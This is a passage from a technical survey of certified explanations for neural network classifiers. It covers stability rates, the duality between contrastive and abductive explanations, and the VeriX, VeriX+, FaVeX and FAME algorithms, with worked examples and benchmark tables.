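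The main experiments used 2,000 inputs per dataset, with two image networks on ImageNet and the language model RoBERTa on tweets. Certified radii were larger for decremental than for incremental stability, probably because the network is more confident when most of the image is visible. An attack run on 250 images often had to alter about half of the features before the prediction changed. This suggests the certified radii are conservative, although a failed attack does not prove stability. Smoothing reduced the accuracy of ResNet50, a convolutional network, more than that of the two Transformers.

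### Estimating how often an addition matters

An explanation fails the incremental test even if only one addition in a million changes the prediction. Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, therefore define the stability rate τᵣ as the share of all masks with at most r added features that leave the prediction unchanged. They call this soft stability and the all-or-nothing version hard stability.

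To estimate τᵣ, their program draws N of these masks at random, runs the classifier on each and counts the unchanged predictions. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of random samples, the estimate is within η of the true rate with probability at least 1 − β if

N ≥ ln(2/β)/(2η²).

With η = β = 0.1, this gives 150 samples. The number depends on neither the radius nor the network, and the result applies to the original, unsmoothed classifier.

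In one example on DebugML, the research group's blog, the LIME and SHAP explanations of the same image look similar but have stability rates of 0.37 and 0.76 at r = 2. So most ways of revealing up to two features change the prediction for the LIME explanation.

Jin and colleagues also use the samples to certify hard stability, but this doesn't guarantee that every mask preserves the prediction. If all 150 samples preserve it, then with 90% confidence at most about 1.5% of the masks change it. Their images have 196 patches, of which 49 form the explanation. At r = 2 there are 10,879 masks, so up to about 165 could still change the prediction. Ruling this out would require checking every mask.

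The experiments used 2,000 ImageNet images and 10,653 tweets. On images, LIME and SHAP had higher stability rates than two gradient-based methods, and all four did better than a random selection of features. On tweets, the differences were less clear. The results extend to r = 100, but a typical mask at that radius reveals only about 74 of the 147 hidden patches, because far more sets contain about 74 patches than close to 100. For the same reason, the stability rate can hardly change beyond a radius of about 90.

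Jin and colleagues report that their method certifies more than MuS, whose guarantees end at a radius of 1/(2λ). However, the curves for the two methods measure different things. The MuS curves show the share of inputs for which no addition of up to r features can change the smoothed prediction, whereas a soft stability rate of 0.9 allows one addition in ten to change the prediction. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that a statistical certificate may not be enough where an adversary chooses the features, and that the results depend on how the features are masked and on the 25% cut-off for the explanation.

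Light smoothing can still help. In tests with λ of at least 0.5, it generally raised the stability rate with little loss of accuracy. Jin and colleagues explain this by writing the classifier's output as a sum of terms, each of which contributes only when all the features in a certain set are visible. Random masking multiplies the term for a set of t features by λᵗ, so it weakens the effect of revealing features, especially in combination. From this they prove that smoothing improves a lower bound on the stability rate if the distance to the decision boundary stays fixed, but smoothing may also reduce that distance.

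### Other certificates for explanations

Stability in this sense concerns the prediction as the explanation grows. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) instead studies whether the explanation itself survives small changes to the input. For each pixel, it certifies whether a smoothed attribution map keeps marking that pixel as important. Thel2 norm of the change is bounded, but any number of pixels may change.

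Such guarantees remain rare. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) describes the tools for certifying predictions as mature, but says that certification for explanations "barely exists".

*Certified Circuits* (2026) studies circuits, the parts of a network that researchers identify as responsible for a behaviour. It limits the number of edits to the set of examples used to find a circuit, and it masks examples instead of pixels. In 40 runs on 100 ImageNet classes, with 1,000 random masks per run, the circuits from different runs overlapped by 97.3% on average.

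*Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) limits the number of features in an explanation. When these features are fixed at their original values and the others are drawn at random from a distribution, the prediction must stay the same with at least a chosen probability. This limit keeps the explanation short enough for a person to use, but does not restrict how many of the other features may vary.

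## What robustness to a few changes says about an explanation

A robustness proof with count limit m guarantees that the prediction holds whichever m features change. An abductive explanation gives this guarantee for only one set of features, those outside the explanation, but that set may contain hundreds of features that all vary at once. Contrastive explanations connect robustness proofs to abductive explanations.

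### Contrastive explanations

A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features whose change can alter the prediction. Some permitted input differs from x only in these features and gets a different class, and no proper subset of them is enough.

*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the idea with a decision tree that predicts whether a user will read or skip a text. The tree predicts "skips" for long texts and for short follow-ups by unknown authors, and "reads" for all other short texts. It therefore predicts "reads" for a short text by a known author that starts a new thread and reaches the user at work. Making this text long changes the prediction, so {length} is a contrastive explanation. Making it a follow-up by an unknown author also changes the prediction, but changing only the thread or only the author does not,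 so {thread, author} is another contrastive explanation.

Let m* be the largest count limit at which the prediction for x is robust, and suppose that some permitted change to x alters the prediction. Then the smallest contrastive explanation has exactly m* + 1 features. It cannot have fewer, because changing m* or fewer features never alters the prediction. At the limit m* + 1, some permitted input gets a different class. Huang and Marques-Silva show in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* that the features in which such an input differs from x contain a contrastive explanation, because changing them is enough to alter the prediction.

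The same number appears in *ExplAIner* (2026), which presents a query language for explaining classifiers. Its "minimum change required" query searches for an input of a different class that differs from the original in as few features as possible, namely m* + 1.

Few-pixel verifiers therefore measure the size of the smallest contrastive explanation. For the images that FocusBranch proved robust at m = 6, this explanation has at least seven pixels.

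### An upper bound on abductive explanations

If the prediction stays the same whichever m* of the n features vary, then fixing any n − m* features guarantees it. Every set of n − m* features is therefore an abductive explanation, though not necessarily a minimal one. A minimal abductive explanation has at most n − m* features, because a larger set would still guarantee the prediction after one feature was dropped.

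How useful this bound is depends on the classifier. In the following examples, every feature is 0 or 1 and the original input is all ones.

| Classifier | n | m* | Bound n − m* | Size of minimal explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of three features | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| The same vote, plus one feature it ignores | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Majority vote of 784 pixels | 784 | 391 | 393 | 393 |
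| Reads one pixel of 784 | 784 | 0 | 784 | 1 |

The second row is the earlier four-feature example, in which fixing any two of the three voting features guarantees the prediction. Changing one vote leaves a majority of two, but changing a second reverses the result, so m* = 1. The bound is exact for the three voting features alone, but each unused feature raises it by one without affecting the explanations. The classifier that uses one pixel has 783 unused pixels, so the bound is the size of the whole image even though a single pixel is enough for an explanation.

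The last two rows also show that a robust prediction need not have a short explanation. The vote of 784 pixels withstands 391 changes, but its explanations contain 393 pixels. The one-pixel classifier has the shortest possible non-empty explanation, but a single change can alter its prediction.

For a 28 by 28 image, a robustness proof at m = 6 lowers the upper bound on the size of an abductive explanation only from 784 pixels to 778. The proof therefore gives almost no information about that size, though it does give useful information about contrastive explanations.

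### Hitting-set duality

A hitting set for a collection of sets contains at least one member of each. Ignatiev and colleagues prove that the minimal abductive explanations of a prediction are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its contrastive explanations, and vice versa. They build on Raymond Reiter's result from the 1980s on diagnosing faulty systems.

If a set of fixed features includes none of the features in some contrastive explanation, those features can all vary and together change the prediction, so the fixed features do not guarantee it. If the set includes at least one feature from every contrastive explanation, the features of a contrastive explanation can never all vary together, so the prediction holds.

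In the reading example, the contrastive explanations are {length} and {thread, author}. An abductive explanation must contain the length and either the thread or the author, which gives {length, thread} and {length, author}. Ignatiev and colleagues call the first the only one, but the second is also valid under the rules, because the user reads every short text by a known author, whether or not it starts a new thread.

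The place where the user reads the text appears in neither kind of explanation. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) points out that this agreement follows from duality, by which a feature belongs to some abductive explanation if and only if it belongs to some contrastive one. Either kind can therefore show whether a feature is irrelevant in the strict sense.

Contrastive explanations also give lower bounds on the size of abductive explanations. *Towards Formal XAI* (2022) uses the fact that every minimal abductive explanation includes each feature that can change the prediction on its own. By the same reasoning, it must include at least one feature from each contrastive pair. If there were ten such single features and five pairs with no feature in common, every abductive explanation would have at least 15 features.

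The count limit gives so little information about abductive explanations because m* depends only on the size of the smallest contrastive explanation, while the size of an abductive explanation depends on how all the contrastive explanations overlap. An abductive explanation must include at least one feature from each of them. The one-pixel classifier has a single contrastive explanation, so one feature is enough. The vote of three has three overlapping pairs, so two features are needed.

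Duality is more informative in the other direction, from abductive explanations to robustness. The smallest set containing at least one feature from every abductive explanation has m* + 1 features. If a prediction has three abductive explanations, no two of which share a feature, any change that alters the prediction must involve at least three features, one from each explanation, so the prediction is robust at m = 2.

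### Computing contrastive explanations

*Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2024) describes an algorithm that uses this connection to find a smallest contrastive explanation. The algorithm keeps a list of abductive explanations and computes a smallest set S that includes at least one feature from each. A verifier then checks whether changing only the features in S can alter the prediction. If it can, S is a smallest contrastive explanation. If not, the features outside S contain an abductive explanation that is not yet on the list, so the algorithm adds it and repeats the process. If the run stops early and the latest S has h features, the prediction is still known to be robust at m = h − 1.

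When a solver can encode the whole classifier, Izza and Marques-Silva prefer a more direct method, in which the solver searches for a permitted input that has a different class and changes as few features as possible.

A minimal contrastive explanation is easier to find than the smallest one, though it may be larger. The basic algorithm starts with all features free and fixes them one at a time. If the verifier still finds an adversarial example, the feature stays fixed. Otherwise, the algorithm frees it again and keeps it in the explanation. This takes one verifier call per feature. A binary search takes fewer calls when the explanation is small, because it can discard many features at once. Izza and Marques-Silva's program, SwiftCXp, runs several of these checks in parallel.

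SwiftCXp, run with 30 parallel processes, found an explanation in every test on networks for MNIST and for traffic signs. A sequential binary search often reached its four-hour limit. The table gives the MNIST results.

| MNIST network | ε | Average contrastive explanation, in pixels | SwiftCXp, average time | Sequential search, average time when it finished | Sequential search, timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
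| Fully connected | 0.08 | 186 | 588 s | 611 s | 20% |
| Small fully connected | 0.08 | 66 | 91 s | 75 s | 35% |
| Convolutional | 0.15 | 572 | 933 s | none finished | 100% |

These explanations are much larger than the sets of pixels changed in attacks on a few-pixel domain, where six or fewer are often enough. The networks and the permitted changes are both different. When no pixel may change by more than 0.08, an attacker usually has to change many pixels to have the same effect as changing a few without that limit.

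These explanations are minimal but not necessarily the smallest possible, so their sizes give only an upper limit on m* + 1. Even if each were the smallest possible, the n − m* bound would be weak, averaging 599 pixels for the first network, 719 for the second and 213 for the third.

### Count limits in the definition of an explanation

Huang and Marques-Silva call explanations limited to nearby inputs, like the ones in these experiments, "distance-restricted". The distance can limit the size of each change, as it does here, or the number of changes.

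The value of ε affects both kinds of explanation. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* gives an example with two features and the original input (1, 1). Suppose the classifier outputs 0 at (½, ½), (0, 1) and (1, 0), and 1 everywhere else. With ε = ½, both features must change to alter the prediction, so m* = 1 and fixing either feature is enough to guarantee the prediction. With ε = 1, changing either feature alone can alter the prediction, so m* = 0 and the only abductive explanation contains both features.

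A count limit in the definition makes the guarantee weaker. An explanation that is valid only for at most m changes has to hit only the contrastive explanations with m or fewer features. For example, a classifier outputs 1 when x₁ is 1 and at least one of x₂, x₃ and x₄ is 1, and the original input is (1, 1, 1, 1). The contrastive explanations are {1} and {2, 3, 4}. With m = 2, {1} is an abductive explanation, because {2, 3, 4} has more than two features and doesn't have to be hit. But changing x₂, x₃ and x₄ together also changes the prediction, so a guarantee without the count limit requires fixing one of them as well. Whenever m is no larger than m*, the count-limited explanation is the empty set.

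Definitions of this kind predate FAME, Boumazouza and colleagues' explanation method. In a 2022 overview, Marques-Silva defined abductive and contrastive explanations under a limit on the number of changed features. Marques-Silva also allowed any constraint on the inputs and noted that duality still holds, so the definitions cover domains that limit both the number and the size of changes.

A year later, Huang and Marques-Silva stated the definitions for a family of distances, explicitly including the number of changed features. They remark that an ordinary abductive explanation, which has no restriction on distance, is the case where the count limit equals n. Their experiments used 45 small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each with five inputs, and kept Marabou's default distance, so they did not test a count limit. *Distance-Restricted Explanations* (2024) developed the theory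 and algorithms further. Izza and Marques-Silva take their definitions from that paper and again include the number of changed features among the possible distances.

Boumazouza and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, they are the first to apply the count-limited domain to abductive explanations. This claim is too broad if it includes definitions. Their new contribution appears to be using the domain as a step in a proof whose final guarantee has no count limit.

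## VeriX and its successors: testing features in a chosen order

A program can find a minimal explanation with about one verifier query per feature. *VERIX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) applied this procedure to image classifiers, limiting the change in each feature to ε. Later work extends VeriX or compares other systems with it. VeriX does not limit how many features may change, so all the features outside the explanation may change at once. This section gives explanation sizes in pixels.

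### The loop

VeriX starts with every feature fixed at its original value and goes through the features in a chosen order. For each one, it uses a verifier to check whether the prediction holds when this feature and all those already freed vary by up to ε. If the verifier proves that it does, VeriX frees the feature. Otherwise, VeriX adds the feature to the explanation and keeps it fixed in all later checks.

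Wu and colleagues illustrate the loop with nine features, tested in order from 1 to 9.

| Feature tested | Features that vary in the query | Does the prediction hold? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | yes | freed |
| 2 | 1, 2 | yes | freed |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3 | yes | freed |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | no | kept |
| 5 | 1, 2, 3, 5 | no | kept |
| 6 | 1, 2, 3, 6 | yes | freed |
| 7 | 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 | yes | freed |
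| 8 | 1, 2, 3, 6, 7, 8 | no | kept |
| 9 | 1, 2, 3, 6, 7, 9 | yes | freed |

The explanation is {4, 5, 8}. The last successful query proves it, because that query lets all six freed features vary together. Each "no" also comes with a counterexample, an input of a different class, so the user gets one counterexample for every feature in the explanation.

### Safe alone, unsafe together

Testing each feature on its own would be easier. The queries would be small and could all run in parallel, whereas VeriX needs the answer to one query before it can pose the next. But, as in the earlier example with four binary features, features that are safe alone may be unsafe together. The same can happen in a ReLU network. Suppose a margin equals

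0.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1),

with the original input at (0, 0) and ε = 1. If only x₁ varies, the sum inside the ReLU never exceeds 0, so the margin stays at 0.5 throughout. The same is true of x₂. If both vary, they can reach (1, 1), where the margin is −0.5 and the prediction changes. Even a perfect verifier would find that neither feature has any effect alone.

VeriX avoids the mistake because its second query lets both features vary. It frees whichever feature comes first and keeps the other.

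### When the result is minimal

One pass through the features is enough because the set of freed features only grows. In the example, VeriX kept feature 4 fixed because the verifier found a counterexample that changes only features 1 to 4. By the end, VeriX has also freed features 6, 7 and 9, but the same counterexample still rules out freeing feature 4.

This argument needs a counterexample for every feature in the explanation. If an incomplete verifier returns "unknown" instead, VeriX keeps the feature, and the explanation may not be minimal.

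Wu and colleagues measured the effect of replacing the exact solver Marabou with DeepPoly, which computes only linear bounds. On MNIST with ε = 0.05, the average explanation grew from 181 to 331 pixels, and the average time fell from 175 to 106 seconds. On traffic signs with ε = 0.005, the average size rose only from 357 to 385, and the time hardly changed. They attribute the smaller gap to the smaller ε, for which linear bounds are often precise enough. Marabou had a limit of 300 seconds per query, so an exact solver can also leave a query undecided in practice.

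### Why the order matters

*Towards Formal Approximated Minimal Explanations of Neural Networks* (Bassan and Katz, 2022), an early version of *Towards Formal XAI*, gives an example of a network with three binary inputs, where the original input is (1, 1, 1). If the loop starts with feature 1, it frees features 1 and 2 and returns {3}. If it starts with feature 3, it frees only that feature and returns {1, 2}. Both explanations are minimal, but the second is twice as large.

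The best strategy is to start with features that are likely to be irrelevant. VeriX estimates the model's sensitivity to each pixel by changing one pixel at a time, setting it to zero or reversing its brightness, and recording how far the score of the predicted class falls. It then tests the least sensitive pixels first. On MNIST, this order gave explanations of 181 pixels on average, compared with 294 for a random order.

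The order also affects running time. As more features become free, the verifier has a larger domain to search, and Bassan and Katz note that this slows it down. A good order frees more features, so it can make later queries harder. VeriX took 175 seconds per MNIST image with the sensitivity order and 157 seconds with a random one.

Methods without proofs are much faster. Anchors, a popular program that selects image segments by sampling, took 13 seconds per MNIST image, but its explanations averaged 495 pixels. When Wu and colleagues combined each of 100 Anchors explanations with 1,000 other images, only 37 explanations preserved the prediction every time. The same table lists VeriX at 100%, but its proofs cover only changes of up to ε, and combining images can change pixels by much more.

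### VeriX+: a better order and larger blocks

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) present a successor, VeriX+, in *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations*, first posted in 2024. For each feature, VeriX+ uses interval or linear bounds to compute a lower bound on the predicted class's score when that feature alone varies by up to ε. It then tests the features with the highest lower bounds first. VeriX's sensitivity test can change a pixel by far more than ε, whereas these bounds apply to the changes the explanation has to allow.

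VeriX+ also tests blocks of features. It splits the ordered list in half and checks whether it can free the whole first half. If so, it moves on to the second half. If not, it splits the first half again and continues down to single features. With a complete verifier, this gives the same explanation as testing the features one by one in the same order.

How many queries this saves depends on the order in which features are tested. In the nine-feature example, splitting each block with the larger half first still takes nine queries. If features 4, 5 and 8 came last, the same method would take seven, because the first query would free five features at once. A 784-pixel image needs two queries if all pixels can vary together, but up to 1,295 if every pixel belongs to the explanation.

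VeriX+ can instead use a variant of QuickXplain, an older algorithm for finding minimal sets of constraints. When this variant cannot free the first half of a block, it tries the second half before splitting either half. The order therefore changes during the search. The resulting explanation may be smaller, but the search usually takes longer.

The last change speeds up individual queries. The verifier checks the rival classes in order of their scores at the original input, so a query is likely to end early if one of them can score higher than the predicted class.

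The table compares the original VeriX with two versions that use binary search. The averages cover the first 100 test images for each network, excluding those that are robust when all pixels vary. The size limit is 0.05 for MNIST and 0.01 for the other two datasets.

| Network | VeriX, pixels | VeriX, time | Binary search in VeriX's order, time | Binary search ordered by bounds, pixels | Binary search ordered by bounds, time |
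|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 187 | 92 s | 30 s | 180 | 28 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 106 | 439 s | 46 s | 101 | 42 s |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 529 | 615 s | 234 s | 334 | 150 s |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 569 | 1,898 s | 394 s | 356 | 251 s |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 589 | 438 s | 292 s | 466 | 239 s |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 665 | 1,617 s | 448 s | 554 | 371 s |

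Most of the time saving comes from the search, and all of the reduction in explanation size comes from the new order. Explanations shrank by about 37% on traffic signs but by only 4% to 5% on MNIST. In the first version of the paper, *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2024) suspect that the MNIST explanations were already close to the smallest possible.

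QuickXplain helped mainly when the order was poor. On the convolutional traffic-sign network, it reduced the average explanation size from 569 to 506 pixels with VeriX's order. With the order based on bounds, it reduced the average by only half a pixel and increased the time from 251 to 330 seconds.

Testing pixels in blocks also saves fewer queries when explanations are larger. In a separate comparison, the QuickXplain version needed 211 queries per image on the convolutional MNIST network, where explanations averaged 82 pixels. On the convolutional CIFAR-10 network, where explanations averaged 489 pixels, it needed 985 queries, only slightly fewer than the 1,024 needed to test every pixel separately.

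The size of an explanation can hint at whether the prediction is correct. For an ordinary MNIST network, Wu and colleagues found that explanations averaged 177 pixels for correct predictions and 399 for incorrect ones. Boumazouza and colleagues later used VeriX+ as the baseline for FAME.

### Counterexamples and smaller networks

Bassan and Katz cut the number of queries by looking for features that must stay in the explanation. One thread of their program frees features while another searches for single features and pairs that can change the prediction. The first thread keeps those single features without a query, and when it frees one member of a pair, it keeps the other without a query too.

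After a failed query, the program also reuses the counterexample. It sets the freed features to their counterexample values and tests each remaining feature on its own. These queries are easy because only one feature varies, and a feature that changes the prediction in one of them must belong to the explanation.

Bassan and Katz tested the program on a network with 40 hidden neurons, using the 100 MNIST images on which it was least confident. Pixels outside the explanation could take any value. Within an hour per image, the program settled 40.4% more features than the earlier method of Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, and its explanations were 9.7% smaller. The explanation found was on average at most 1.61 times as large as the smallest one, based on the lower bound from the single features and pairs.

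Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, reduce the computation each query needs. Their program merges neurons that behave similarly, which produces a smaller network whose outputs are intervals that always contain the original network's outputs. So if fixing a set of features guarantees the prediction in the smaller network, it also guarantees it in the original.

A failed query is less conclusive, because merging may have made the intervals too wide. In one of the paper's examples, with a single feature fixed, the score intervals are 17–59 for the predicted class and 4–28 for the competing class. These overlap, so the proof fails. The program then runs the original network on the counterexample it found. If the prediction changes, the feature being tested stays in the explanation. If not, the program splits some of the merged neurons and tries again. In the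 example, this narrows the intervals to 37–55 and 8–22, which proves the guarantee.

This technique, called abstraction-refinement, produces the same explanation as the plain loop. It reduced the time by 41% on MNIST, 36% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on traffic signs. When Bassan and colleagues stopped both methods after 100 seconds on MNIST, the average explanation had 204 pixels with abstraction and 409 without.

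### FaVeX: reusing work between queries

Successive queries in the loop often differ by only one feature, yet VeriX and VeriX+ start each one from scratch. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026; first posted in December 2025) introduces FaVeX, which carries over two kinds of information from one query to the next.

If the verifier had to split on the signs of certain neurons to answer one query, FaVeX starts branch and bound in the next query with the same splits. It also reuses the input where the search for counterexamples ended, which is close to changing class even when the search fails. The next search starts from that input and changes only the newly added feature, so it is much smaller.

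FaVeX also begins with binary search but switches to testing features individually once it finds one that it cannot free. De Palma and colleagues argue that long runs of irrelevant features are unlikely after that point.

All the search strategies were run with the same verifier. On a traffic-sign network with two hidden layers of 50 neurons, testing one feature at a time took 688 seconds per image, binary search took 477 and FaVeX took 30. Reusing the case splits cut binary search's time to 275 seconds, the restricted counterexample search cut it to 55, and switching to single features cut it to 30.

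On this network, FaVeX's search gave explanations averaging 852 pixels with VeriX's feature order, 290 with VeriX+'s, and 287 with its own. FaVeX ranks features by a bound on the margin instead of the predicted class's score. On MNIST, however, VeriX+'s order gave the smallest explanations for the network with 50 neurons per layer.

The gains were smaller on convolutional networks with about 25,000 and 230,000 neurons. Binary search was slower than testing single features in three of four experiments, because the explanations were large and the program had to split most blocks down to single pixels. Reusing case splits did not help either. FaVeX was still the fastest method in all four experiments, taking 5% to 47% less time than testing single features.

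### Features the verifier cannot settle

De Palma and colleagues show an explanation of one MNIST digit for the larger of these networks and call it "too large to be meaningful". It covers much of the image, and most of it may be included only because the verifier ran out of time. They therefore propose verifier-optimal explanations, which divide the remaining features into those with a known counterexample and those the verifier could not resolve.

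The unsettled features continue to vary in later queries. De Palma and colleagues show this with a small network that has nine inputs. The ordinary loop frees features 1 to 5 and 8, finds a counterexample for feature 6, and times out on 7 and 9. In the new version, feature 7 continues to vary after the timeout, and the verifier then finds counterexamples for 8 and 9. The explanation is {6, 7, 8, 9}, with only feature 7 unsettled.

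The next table gives the results for the convolutional networks, with a limit of 60 seconds per query. The averages cover ten images for the smaller network and three for the larger one.

| Network | Ordinary explanation, pixels | Time | Pixels with a counterexample | Unsettled pixels | Time for both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 25,000 neurons | 248 | 2,690 s | 160 | 94 | 613 s |
| CIFAR-10, 25,000 neurons | 461 | 8,984 s | 210 | 252 | 1,151 s |
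| MNIST, 230,000 neurons | 452 | 14,318 s | 207 | 249 | 4,447 s |
| CIFAR-10, 230,000 neurons | 731 | 25,487 s | 467 | 266 | 6,533 s |

The ordinary loop found no counterexamples on these networks, so every pixel in its explanations was included because of a timeout. The new version found hundreds in much less time, probably because letting the unsettled pixels vary gives the search more ways to change the prediction. The explanations grew by less than 3%.

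A counterexample is weaker evidence here than in VeriX because it may depend on changes to unsettled features that the final explanation fixes. In the nine-input example, the new version keeps feature 8 in the explanation, even though the verifier had already proved that this feature can vary together with features 1 to 5. The explanation therefore does not meet the definition in the December 2025 preprint by De Palma and colleagues, which requires that the verifier be unable to free any further feature. If the verifier settles every query, the two kinds of explanation are the same.

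De Palma and colleagues judge the new explanations more meaningful because the pixels with counterexamples in the MNIST image suggest a recognisable change to the digit, but they did not test this with users. Wu and colleagues, who also measure quality by size, acknowledge that there is no consensus on whether size is the right measure.

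## FAME: how a limit on changed features lets many be freed at once

In VeriX and its successors, each query depends on the answer to the previous one, because features (individual input values) that are safe to free individually may be unsafe to free together. FAME (Formal Abstract Minimal Explanations), which Boumazouza and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, can free many features after computing linear bounds once. It tightens those bounds by using the limit on how many features may change.

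The idea of freeing features in batches came before the count limit. In a June talk, *Leveraging Verification to Enhance Formal Explainable AI for Neural Networks*, Boumazouza (2025) reported that one bound computation freed an average of 286 of 784 MNIST pixels. The slides do not mention a count limit. Boumazouza proposed ordering the features with statistical attribution methods, whereas FAME ranks them by numbers taken from the bounds.

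### A certificate for a whole batch

The lead of a rival class is its score minus that of the predicted class, which is the margin with its sign reversed. The prediction holds while every lead is negative. For each rival i, linear bound propagation produces a linear function that is at least as large as the lead everywhere in the domain. FAME takes two things from this function. The baseline bᵢ is its value at the original input x, and the cost of feature j is the most that this feature can add to it,

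cᵢⱼ = |wᵢⱼ|ε,

where wᵢⱼ is the feature's weight in the function. A cost is never negative, because a feature can always keep its original value.

If only the features in a set A vary, rival i's lead is at most bᵢ plus the costs of those features. The batch certificate takes the worst rival:

Φ(A) = the largest value, over all rivals i, of bᵢ + the sum of cᵢⱼ over j in A.

When Φ(A) ≤ 0, no rival can overtake the predicted class, and FAME frees all of A together. (At exactly 0 a tie is possible. The function for checking a box in Airbus' *decomon package*, the documentation of the library that FAME uses for its bounds, gives a guarantee only if the result is negative.)

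Unlike combining the results of separate tests, adding up the costs is safe, because the linear function holds for every combination of changes in the domain. The sum therefore covers the worst combination within A.

The baseline is usually higher than the rival's true lead at x, because the upper lines that replace uncertain ReLU neurons add error even where no input has changed. If this error pushes the baseline above zero for any rival, Φ is positive before any feature varies, and the program cannot free any features.

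### Filling the batch

FAME looks for the largest set A with Φ(A) ≤ 0. This is a knapsack problem in which each feature is an item of equal value and each rival class has its own weight limit, −bᵢ. With two classes there is only one rival, so the best choice is to take features in order of increasing weight until the next one no longer fits. Boumazouza and colleagues describe the problem with more classes as NP-hard. A mixed-integer solver can handle moderate sizes, but they prefer a greedy rule.

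The rule divides each cost by the corresponding limit to express it as a share of that limit. It finds each feature's largest share across all rivals, then picks the feature whose largest share is smallest. The program adds that feature to A if it fits within the limits, and otherwise discards it and tries the next. The paper's example has two rivals, with limits of 10 and 20.

| Feature | Cost for rival 1 | Cost for rival 2 | Share of limit 1 | Share of limit 2 | Larger share |
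|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.3 |

The program adds feature 3 and then feature 1, which brings the totals to 5 and 11. Feature 2 would raise the first total to 12, so the program leaves it out. No other choice frees more than two features.

The greedy rule can miss the best batch. Suppose both limits are 10, and three features would use up (5, 5), (6, 0) and (0, 6) of them. The program picks the first, because its larger share is only 0.5, and then neither of the others fits. The other two together would use (6, 6), which is within both limits. A poor choice leaves the explanation larger than necessary but does not make it false.

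### Where the count limit helps

FAME computes the linear functions on the count-limited domain Ω^m(x) and requires the selected batch A to have at most m features. A program can also select a batch using functions computed on the whole ε-box, but those functions have to hold even when every feature changes, although the batch may contain only some of the features.

This is sound because changing only features in A, each by at most ε, always gives an input in Ω^m(x), where the linear functions are valid. The guarantee therefore holds however many features in A change at once, even though the proof uses a limit on the number of changed features.

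As in the first toy case, the limit takes effect at the inner neurons, where it narrows the ranges and so reduces the error of the linear bounds. This can lower the baseline and change the weights from which the program computes the costs.

Each feature that changes may still move by the full ε, whatever the limit m. If the classifier is linear in its inputs, the baseline and costs are therefore the same for every m, and the limit only caps the batch size. The top-m rule matters when the program computes the range of each neuron. It is not used in the last step, because Φ already counts only the costs of the features in A.

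It therefore matters how the program obtains these ranges. In *Introducing DECOMON* (2025), a presentation of the library, FAME co-author Ducoffe explains that backward bound propagation needs an interval for every nonlinear neuron in advance. The program can get these intervals from a quick forward pass, or recursively, by running the backward method separately on each part of the network that leads up to a neuron. If the forward pass uses only intervals, the count limit acts directly in the first layer and its effect weakens afterwards, as in Chiang and colleagues' verifier. With the recursive method, the program can apply the top-m rule at every neuron. Boumazouza and colleagues say they used CROWN, Ducoffe's name for the recursive method.

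### An example with four features

Suppose that four features start at 0, with ε = 1, and that the network has a single neuron with

z = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + 2.5.

The only rival class has a lead of ReLU(z) − 4.6, which is −2.1 at the original input. Each freed feature can raise the lead by 1, so any two features can vary safely, with a lead of at most −0.1. Freeing three could raise it to 0.9, so the largest set that can safely be freed has two features.

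FAME tries every m because the best one is not known in advance. For m = 1 and m = 2, z stays positive and the linear function equals the true lead. For m = 3, z ranges from −0.5 to 5.5, and the upper line for the neuron is 5.5(z + 0.5)/6. At z = 2.5 this line gives 2.75 instead of 2.5, so the baseline rises to −1.85. Each freed feature can then add up to about 0.92, the slope of the line, to this baseline.

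| m | Range of z | Baseline | Cost of each feature | Φ for two features | Features freed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 3.5 | −2.10 | 1.00 | not allowed | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 to 4.5 | −2.10 | 1.00 | −0.10 | 2 |
| 3 | −0.5 to 5.5 | −1.85 | 0.92 | −0.02 | 2 |
| 4 | −1.5 to 6.5 | −1.35 | 0.81 | 0.28 | 1 |

With m = 1, there is room for a second feature, but the proof covers changes to only one feature at a time. With m = 4, the domain is the full box, and the bound is too loose to free more than one feature. Raising m therefore allows a larger batch but loosens the bound. FAME keeps the largest batch it finds.

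With ε = 2, only one feature can vary safely. The baseline for the full box is then 0.65, so the program could not free any features using that baseline. With m = 1, z stays between 0.5 and 4.5 and the baseline is still −2.1, so the program can free one feature at a cost of 2.

The example also shows why the neuron's range must depend on m. If the program always used the range for the full box, every row of the table would have the same baseline and cost as the last row, and the scan would never free more than one feature at once.

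Testing features one at a time reaches the same answer when ε = 1. The verifier proves that {1} can be freed, then {1, 2}, and fails on {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 4}. Freeing two features this way takes two successful calls. One bound computation with m = 2 frees both, but the program has to find that m. The scan in the table takes four bound computations, as many as the single tests, and FAME then runs further rounds.

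On a 784-pixel image, a full scan would take 784 bound computations in the first round alone. These are independent, so unlike single tests, they can run in parallel. If m features can be freed on Ω^m(x), then m − 1 of them can usually be freed on the smaller domain Ω^(m−1)(x), so a binary search could look for the largest m at which the batch is full. This would take about ten bound computations. It would find the best batch if the bounds always tighten on smaller domains and the greedy rule always finds the largest batch.

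### Later rounds and the refined domain

After freeing a set A, FAME computes new bounds and looks for more features. The features in A must remain free to vary, so the count limit now applies only to the others. The refined domain is

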